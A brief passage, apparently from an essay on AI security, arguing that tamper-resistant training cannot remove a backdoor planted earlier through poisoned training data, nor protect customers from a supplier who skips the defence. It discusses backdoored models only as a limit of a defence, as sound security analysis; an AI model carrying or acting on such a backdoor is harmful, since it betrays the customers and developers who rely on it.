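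Even successful tamper-resistant training would protect only a model that was sound when its developer released it. It doesn't remove a backdoor that entered earlier through the training data. It also can't protect customers from a dishonest supplier, who can skip the defence when training the model.
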